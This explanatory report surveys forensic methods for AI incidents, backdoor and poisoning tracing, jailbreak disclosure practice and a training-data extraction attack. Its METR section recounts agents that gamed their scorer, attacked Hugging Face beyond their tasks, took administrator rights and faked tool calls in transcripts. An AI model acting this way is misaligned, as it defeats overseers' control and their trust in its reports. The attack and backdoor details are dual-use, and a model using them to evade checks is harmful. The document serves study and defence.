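When the researchers asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it checks periodically. An investigator who looked only at the scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

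Gruber and Hilgert give three reasons for such differences: the model makes random choices as it writes, the text it receives changes as the agent's notes and files change, and outside services may respond differently from one occasion to the next. Even after fixing every setting they could, they could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. The configuration files and folder layout stayed the same from run to run, but the model's writing and choice of tools varied. Investigators can therefore use a catalogue made in the lab to decide where to look, but not to predict exactly what a particular request will have left there.

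OpenClaw does not keep the complete context window. Investigators have to reconstruct it from notes, timestamps and earlier tool calls, and they may miss changes the owner made by hand. The study covered one version of the program on Linux and excluded main memory and network traffic. OpenClaw changes quickly, so the catalogue will need updating.

Chat programs leave simpler traces. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, which run open-weight models on the user's own computer. People often choose them for privacy, because their prompts do not go to a company. Murtuza still recovered plain-text prompt histories and logs of which models people had used. Llama.cpp was harder to investigate because it has no fixed installation folder.

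Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, posed as criminals on a test computer at Southern Illinois University. They got ChatGPT to write an email in the name of an invented bank, then deleted the application. Text from the email was still in the computer's memory, which they had captured without restarting the machine. Traces of the application also remained in Windows' settings database, even after they had switched the computer off. Neither experiment included disk encryption, which could make much of this evidence inaccessible.

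### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking the ExploitGym hacking test. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report names no university among the investigators, although university researchers had led the design of ExploitGym. OpenAI also carried out its own investigation. It did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models worth about $400,000.

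The team worked with two main sets of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each with the full reasoning of a single agent. Few grey-box investigators would get unsummarised reasoning. But after the incident, OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The team therefore could not run it to replay events and test their explanations.

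OpenAI chose which records the investigators received. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI eventually gave them a much larger set, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The additional records changed the investigators' account. Until their third visit, they had thought a recurring term was a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

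The team checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the times and tested the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

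With these records, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also largely explain why the agents attacked. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they began trying to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

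The reliability of the records is less certain. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. Those the team found were small, easily spotted tests, but a more ambitious forgery might have left no sign. Baggili and Behzadan predicted in 2019 that criminals would find ways to mislead investigations of AI systems, but in this case the AI systems themselves tried to falsify the records.

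The message board raises a similar problem, because agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out. A hash would not have settled this, since it could only show that nobody had altered the copy after OpenAI made it.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators checked what they could, but they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. An expert witness would struggle to give a court an error rate for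 this method. But the team could not have done a similar investigation in six days without it.

METR's investigation covered seven agreed questions and a period that OpenAI had chosen. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

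One reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wanted this required by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants outside experts to have broader access after serious incidents, so that they can run the models involved and analyse the training data.

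## How can harmful behaviour be traced to a model's data or weights?

Logs can record what an AI system did, but the cause may be in its training data, a document it read or its weights. University labs have developed methods for searching each of these. They have also developed tests of whether one model derives from another, which are useful when a flaw in a popular model may have spread to models built on it.

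### Which training examples caused a failure?

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on pictures from several suppliers, and the model then classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. One supplier may have poisoned some of its pictures to plant a backdoor. The company cannot find the poisoned pictures by testing them one at a time, because each has almost no effect by itself, and there are far too many combinations to try.

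Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, from the University of Chicago, search for guilty groups instead. The investigator needs the model, all of its training data, and the input that failed together with the wrong label. The search then runs as follows:

1. For each training example, use a gradient to estimate how the model's weights would change if the model forgot that example.
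2. Sort the examples into two groups according to these estimates.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give every label equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest. Then show the copy the input that failed.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original was, discard the group as innocent. Without the innocent examples, poison makes up a larger share of what the model has learned, so the wrong label tends to become more likely.
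5. Split the remaining examples and repeat until no more can be discarded. Those left over are the suspected poison.

The team measured the model's confidence in the wrong label by the loss,

L = −log P(wrong label),

which is small when the model is confident. In one experiment, they planted a BadNets backdoor, of the kind that made stop signs look like speed limits, in a model trained on 50,000 small pictures. The loss on the failed inputs averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. When the model forgot an innocent group, the loss fell to 0.02, or about 98%. When it forgot the poisoned group, the loss jumped to 6.91, or about 0.1%. The search took about three rounds on average.

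For this attack, 99.5% of the examples the search flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged 98.9% of all the poisoned examples (its recall). If 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned, the search would miss 55 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% across all the attacks the team tried on image and malware classifiers.

The poisoned examples that the search missed often had little effect on the attack. In an attack on face recognition that used real eyeglasses as the trigger, removing only the missed pictures lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisoned pictures were removed at random.

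Shan and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked. In one test, they added up to 10,000 extra pictures designed to make innocent and poisoned data harder to tell apart. The attacker could make the poison harder to trace only by making it much less effective: precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21.0%.

A wrong label may also have causes other than poisoning. The team tested the search on ordinary mistakes and on inputs altered to fool a clean model, and it never attributed either to the training data. However, they warn that someone could design a failure to make an innocent supplier look guilty. The search identifies training examples but not who supplied them, so the company also needs trustworthy records of their source.

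The method has not been shown to work on the training data of a large language model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Another team adapted it to documents in a retrieval store, with mixed results. Scale is one obstacle. The Chicago team's backdoored images made up 10% of the training data by default, whereas Souly and colleagues poisoned language models with a tiny fraction of 1%. The search also requires a calculation for every training example.

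Another method, influence functions, estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The Chicago team tried it on the small-picture backdoor and got less than 69% precision and recall. On a larger collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used faster approximations on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they could search only part of the training data. They were studying how models generalise and did not test whether the method could identify a poisoner.

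### Which document caused a bad answer?

Poisoned documents in a retrieval store are easier to trace, because an investigator can remove a document and ask the question again without retraining the model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool for tracing these documents, built by researchers at Nankai University in China and the universities of North Texas and Louisville in the US. It needs the user's question, the wrong answer and access to the store, but not the model's weights.

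RAGForensics fetches the documents that best match the question, usually five. It then asks a language model whether each one is written to induce the wrong answer, without judging whether that answer is true. It sets aside the flagged documents, fetches the next best matches and repeats the check until it has five documents that the model has not flagged. If an attacker has planted five documents and they are the top five matches, the tool should remove all of them in the first round and find five harmless ones in the second.

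The team tested three attacks on three sets of questions. The tool classified at least 97.4% of documents correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. The Chicago method, adapted to the same task, recognised nearly all documents with blunt instructions, but was only 67% to 83% accurate on those with plausible false text.

The researchers then tested RAGForensics against two tricks that an attacker might use. They either added a sentence to each poisoned document claiming that the document would lead to the correct answer, or put the correct answer in the text. Accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 100%, and the tool never missed more than 4.7% of the poisoned documents.

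These results did not hold for four other attacks, which make an assistant refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, found that RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned documents on two sets of questions. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the documents that misled the language model judging them.

The newer study presents RAGOrigin, which relies less on a model's opinion. It ranks the documents by their similarity to the question and divides them into blocks of five. It gives the assistant one block at a time and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. The search stops when half the blocks tried have failed to reproduce it. If the first block reproduces the answer and the second does not, there are ten suspects. Each suspect then gets a score,

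R = (S + Q + A) / 3,

where S is the document's similarity to the question, Q is how well a small language model can predict the question from the document, and A is how well it can predict the wrong answer. The tool first puts all three on a common scale. It then divides the suspects into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high scorers as poisoned.

RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless documents in the main tests and missed almost none of the poisoned ones, including those that had defeated RAGForensics. After the team deleted the flagged documents, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. A trace took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent. The researchers report that the tool also withstood three evasion attacks, but they designed those attacks themselves, as they had for RAGForensics.

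Both tools assume that the user reports a real error. With RAGForensics, the investigator can also check whether the documents caused the error by removing the suspected documents and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer returns, poisoning was probably not the cause. RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that aim for random errors, because the wrong answer gives too little information about which document to suspect.

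Neither tool can establish intent. An outdated web page that names a company's former chief executive would also match the question and induce the wrong answer. To tell a mistake from an attack, an investigator would have to find out who added the page and when. It would also help to know which words caused the wrong answer, especially when a long email contains one malicious sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to narrow the trace from a whole document to the characters responsible.

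### Was the running model altered?

The model in use may differ from the copy on file. An intruder may have replaced it, or it may have kept learning after deployment, which gives attackers a chance to corrupt it. An investigator who tests only the copy on file would miss the change.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Georgia Tech, describes a way to recover the running copy of a model. The tool starts from an image of the computer's main memory and the memory of its graphics processor. It finds the Python objects that describe the model's layers and follows them to lower-level data structures, which show where the weights are stored. It then collects the weights, rebuilds the model and loads it into a working program in the lab, where the investigator can test it with full access.

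The team recovered 30 models with 100% accuracy and got all of them running again. The models classified pictures, road signs or film reviews and used several versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common software libraries. They were small by current standards. A large language model may be spread over many processors, and its operator would have to let someone copy the memory while the model was still loaded.

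After recovering a model, an investigator still has to establish whether anyone has tampered with it. If the weights should never change, the investigator can compare them with a trusted copy, and any difference proves an alteration. A model meant to keep learning is expected to differ from the copy, so the investigator has to look for harmful behaviour instead.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

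Backdoor detection starts with a suspect model and perhaps a few clean examples, but no input known to have made the model misbehave. One approach, trigger inversion, searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same label. If a tiny patch makes the model classify almost any road sign as a speed limit sign, the model may contain a backdoor. Another approach trains a detector on the weights of many models, some clean and some with known backdoors.

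TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested such detectors. NIST ran them on models that the competing teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors. A team from Purdue and Rutgers universities was among the most successful. *Piccolo* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's detector for language classifiers. They tested it on 3,839 models from TrojAI and earlier research. Its accuracy was above 90% in most settings, and it came top in two of TrojAI's three language rounds.

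False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. If a classifier has learned to recognise deer mainly by their antlers, pasting antlers onto a picture of a horse may change its label, although nobody planted that behaviour. In *EX-RAY* (2021), largely the same team checked whether a suspected trigger consisted only of features that normally distinguish the two labels. The check removed 78% to 100% of an earlier detector's false alarms on TrojAI and other models, but missed backdoors rose by as much as 30%.

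Whether a detector works also depends on the kind of trigger. When Shan and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a well-known form of trigger inversion, it worked well on the simple sticker backdoor but found no trigger for the eyeglasses or malware backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of inputs and outputs will find. In some simple kinds of model, the backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with access to the weights. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely but cannot prove that a model is safe.

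### Does one model derive from another?

A company may suspect that a competitor has copied its model in breach of a licence, or a regulator may want to find every product built on a model with a known flaw. Staeves and colleagues found no adequate way to recognise a stolen copy from its files. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use the models' outputs instead, which requires only black-box access.

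One test for whether a model was derived from another works because further training usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected child and counts how often their outputs agree. Some agreement is normal, since all language models learn similar patterns. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with unrelated models and checks whether the suspected pair agrees more often than chance could explain.

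Suppose the child picks the same next word as the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the same word as the closest unrelated model on 540. If the true rates were equal and the two counts independent, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur about once in 7,000 tests. With 62 and 54 matches out of 100 prompts, the evidence would be weak, because such a gap would occur about once in eight tests. The tester also needs stronger evidence when comparing many models, because some large gaps will occur by chance.

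On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90%. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so they were much smaller than leading commercial ones. Heavy retraining can remove the resemblance, so a negative result does not prove that two models are unrelated. Two independent models may also appear related if the unrelated models used for comparison are all older or trained on different languages. High agreement alone cannot show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

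### From indicator to cause

The published precision of a provenance test can mislead a court because it depends on the proportion of derived models in the test set. A hypothetical test might flag 85% of derived models and 5% of unrelated ones. If 500 of 1,000 models are derived, the test flags 425 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 94%. If a regulator screens 1,000 models of which only 20 are derived, the test flags 17 correctly and 49 wrongly, and precision drops to 26%. A judge who applies the Daubert guidelines should therefore ask for the false alarm rate and for the other evidence against the particular model.

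An indicator such as a high score is a reason to suspect a cause. To demonstrate the cause, an investigator has to change one thing, keep the rest the same and see whether the harm stops. This takes little work with a retrieval store. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the investigator can ask the question 50 times with the suspect document and 50 times without it, then put it back to see whether the wrong answer returns. If the wrong answer stops when the document is removed and returns when it is restored, that is good evidence that the document caused it, provided that the model and settings are the ones used when the harm occurred.

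For training data, the equivalent experiment is to retrain the model without the suspected examples. The Chicago method approximates this by making a copy of the model forget them. This gives stronger evidence than a resemblance between examples, but weaker evidence than retraining. With a backdoor, the investigator can show that a trigger works whenever it appears, but still has to rule out an accidental weakness. An outsider using a provenance test can't run an experiment of this kind. The test may be most useful for persuading a court to order the developer to hand over training records, which could settle the question.

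Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for examining a large model's internals are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. They also want investigators to consider that the system may have produced a harmful answer without any attack. A regulator can reasonably act on an indicator by demanding logs or pausing a product while somebody checks, but blaming a supplier for sabotage requires evidence that the data caused the failure, reliable records that the supplier provided the data, and some reason to believe the supplier did so on purpose. Shan and colleagues likewise want a person to confirm the findings before anyone takes permanent action.

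## How is a flaw reported to the developer?

When a university lab finds a flaw in a commercial AI system, usually only the developer can repair it, and until then anyone else who learns of the flaw may exploit it. Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected developers first and publish after an agreed time for repair. The practice developed around ordinary software, and it works less well for jailbreaks and other misbehaviour by models.

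### How software security handles it

This procedure suits faults in serving software, such as those the GRIEF fuzzer found. The finder sends the developers a private report with the steps to reproduce the fault. The developers confirm it and write a fix while the finder keeps the details secret, typically for up to a few months. The fault gets a number in the CVE catalogue, so that everyone who runs the program can check whether their version has it. OpenAI, for example, shares the reserved number with the finder and keeps the entry private until disclosure. The finder receives public credit on publication.

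The prospect of publication pressures the developer to fix the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of fixes. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports.

A flaw in a shared component may affect dozens of companies, and the finder may not know which ones. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It receives the report, coordinates repairs among the affected companies and publishes an advisory when the repairs are available. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that no single company can then suppress a finding indefinitely. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close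 a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the institute now also has a response team for AI security.

### Why AI flaws are harder to report

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, as Zou and colleagues found with their suffixes. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) gives this as a reason repairs are urgent. But Anthropic, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, asks anyone who finds such a flaw to report it separately to each affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

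A jailbreak has no single faulty line of code for the developer to correct, and it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a claimed flaw in a machine learning model therefore has to meet a statistical standard, unlike an ordinary software bug. They add that many important reports of bias fall outside the accepted definition of a security vulnerability. An unannounced change to a hosted model can also make the evidence impossible to reproduce, as it can in forensic examination.

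In 2024, organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON tested a procedure designed for these problems. Participants received a written statement of what the model was for, submitted reports with statistical evidence and took disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues regard this as proof that the approach is feasible at scale, but everyone at the event had agreed to its rules, unlike a company that receives an unexpected email about a flaw.

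Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to agree on a flaw's severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using the model on 12 June, three days after its release. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users until 1 July.

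Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Developers often have to accept a similar tradeoff when they repair a jailbreak, and the repair may not last.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and without pay. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable had refused to review some insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. She thought the model was working as intended. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, described the severity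 as contested. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly needed a favourable result, but it was right to measure how much the jailbreak added to what existing tools could do.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues, a group led from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and the company Hugging Face, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. The table shows seven of the 12 systems and the group's own system, FLARE-AI.

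| System | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's security form | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's form for AI vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | No | 15 | 53 |
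| FLARE-AI | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, which matters to researchers who fear legal trouble for having tested a product. That number may since have fallen, because Anthropic's form ran on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026).

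Finders told the group that long reporting forms would put them off, but developers wanted to know the exact model and version, and whether the finder had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms had a field for the model's name but none for its version or how the finder had used it. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms. The group also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

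### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a doctoral student finds a jailbreak that gets models from three companies to explain how to commit insurance fraud. With FLARE-AI, the student fills in one form, which first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers are no, yes and no, so the system treats the case as a vulnerability and skips the questions that don't apply. If the third answer were yes, the system would stop the report and direct the student to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

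The student then selects the three models and describes the flaw, its likely effects and the steps to reproduce it. Statistics are optional but would be worth including. Suppose the jailbreak worked in 40 of 50 attempts on the first model, 22 on the second and 3 on the third. Without these figures, an engineer at the third company who tried it once would probably see a refusal and close the case. The student also states whether the jailbreak is already public and when a paper will appear. Coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what is urgent, but only CERT/CC's and Google's systems collect it, out of the 12 surveyed.

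Finally, the system produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients, in this case the three developers, CERT/CC and some public databases. The student can change the list, or download the file and send it personally. The system is designed to give databases only the public information and developers the full technical details, so that the working jailbreak does not become public by accident. At CERT/CC, specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the three companies and with others that have built products on their models.

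Classifying a flaw is harder than these questions suggest. Longpre and colleagues include an example of a completed report, about the attack that recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models. They mark the flaw as having already caused harm, although Carlini's team carried out the attack with OpenAI's permission and saw no immediate practical harm.

It is unclear whether any developer has yet repaired a flaw because of a FLARE-AI report. When the system went public on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre called it a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that is a much smaller commitment than acting on reports. For now, the student may have to send the file to some of the three companies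 by hand. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### The dispute over secrecy

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave make a broader complaint about developers. Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, a non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced the leaderboard of universal jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks to companies, so they know the reporting process from experience but also have a stake in changing it.

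According to their essay, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any definite route for reporting a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they have them at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Somebody may have read his message and acted on it, but he had no way to know whether it was safe to publish.

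OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that concern biological or chemical weapons. Researchers have to apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". They find it unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. That fits badly with Anthropic's general policy, under which finders should warn other affected companies.

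The developer also decides how serious a reported jailbreak is. Anthropic sets rewards by an internal rubric and at its own discretion, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies underrate the severity of jailbreaks because admitting to a serious one is embarrassing. They don't present a set of wrongly graded reports, but base this claim on companies' incentives and their own dealings with developers.

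Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. A jailbreak is often just text, so anyone who reads a working one can try it within minutes, while the developer may need weeks to train a new classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. This seems better than permanent silence, because a jailbreak that no longer works is of little use to attackers, and if it still works on another company's model, that company needs to know.

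Google's objection, as quoted in the essay, is different: disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a single bad answer but could not describe a method of attack or follow up a report. An individual report can lead to a useful repair, even though Google is right that no single repair will end jailbreaks. Anthropic's classifier, which was aimed at one reported technique, was ready within three weeks of the government's order.

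A channel open to everybody also takes a lot of work to run. According to Ng, HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Apple received a flood of poor reports written with AI and limited the number researchers could send, which stopped an Italian company from reporting a serious flaw in macOS. Jailbreaks could make the problem worse, since a small change of wording is enough to produce another report. Some security researchers therefore suggested to Longpre and colleagues that FLARE-AI should detect reports with similar meanings as well as identical ones.

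OpenAI has done part of what critics asked. In July 2026, it made its temporary biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but the programme remains private (OpenAI, 2026). Arghire of SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also has a separate safety bounty with rewards of up to $7,500. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, according to Generation Digital's company blog post *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*.

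### Anthropic's severity scale

After the government's intervention, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies, but they receive no payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same terms for jailbreaks about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

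In software security, a standard scoring system lets companies compare the severity of vulnerabilities. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks, so Anthropic published a draft scale for the cyber kind, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
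- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders can raise the result, for example if no fix is expected, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is automatically CJS-0.

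Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it shortly before that would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By this logic, the Amazon jailbreak would also score low, if one accepts Anthropic's tests of other models.

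The result therefore depends heavily on which existing tools the grader counts. With the student's jailbreak, each of the three companies could argue that attackers can already get the same help from the other two. To rule out this argument, graders would have to agree to compare the jailbreak with what attackers could do before anyone had it.

Scoring jailbreaks on discoverability is sensible for deciding which to repair first, but it would be a poor basis for rewards. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, scores zero, while a public one gets full marks. A researcher who posted a jailbreak online would therefore earn a higher score than one who reported it privately.

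### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to coordinate reports of jailbreaks, as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at the same time. After the repair, it would help researchers publish their findings, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers and release figures on how long each company took to fix the flaw. Stanford CRFM had proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025.

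Parts of a reporting system already exist. 0DIN, a bug bounty run by Mozilla, collects jailbreaks for many companies' models. It claims in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that it had a stock of them before the Fable 5 affair. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about weaknesses, but outsiders cannot see how much they use it. The US government has set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it receives reports of software vulnerabilities, helps to repair them, and overlaps with several private schemes. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports on a US bill that would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database.

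Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by not storing reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks and follows their repair has to store them. If it pays researchers with developers' money, it could also be reluctant to give a major funder's model a bad grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that experts from outside the companies check the most serious cases and that the organisation publish its statistics. Even then, the organisation would need the right to publish a finding when a developer objects, or it would have less influence over developers than CERT/CC has over software companies.

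## How has university research changed deployed AI systems?

University research changes a product most directly when a developer fixes a flaw that researchers have reported. It can also influence products through developers' pre-release tests, the defences they adopt, academics' start-ups, and standards and laws. The evidence of influence is strongest for fixes, because dates and technical details can show what prompted them.

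### The ChatGPT training-data leak

In July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on another attack when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt repeated a word several times. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this behaviour exposed text from the model's training data. The team also included researchers from the University of Washington, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and ETH Zurich, though headlines credited Google.

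A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, and memorises some of it. Further training turns it into a chatbot, which normally answers questions and rarely recites what it has memorised. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to repeat a single word forever. After several hundred repetitions, it often began to produce unrelated text instead, as a model without the chatbot training would. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from the training data.

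OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team looked for copied text by searching for the model's output in a nine-terabyte dataset they had combined from public collections of web text. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens between those collections and news articles written later, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

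For $200 in queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorised details, such as real people's email addresses and phone numbers. These figures are probably too low, because when the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, while their dataset contained only 70.

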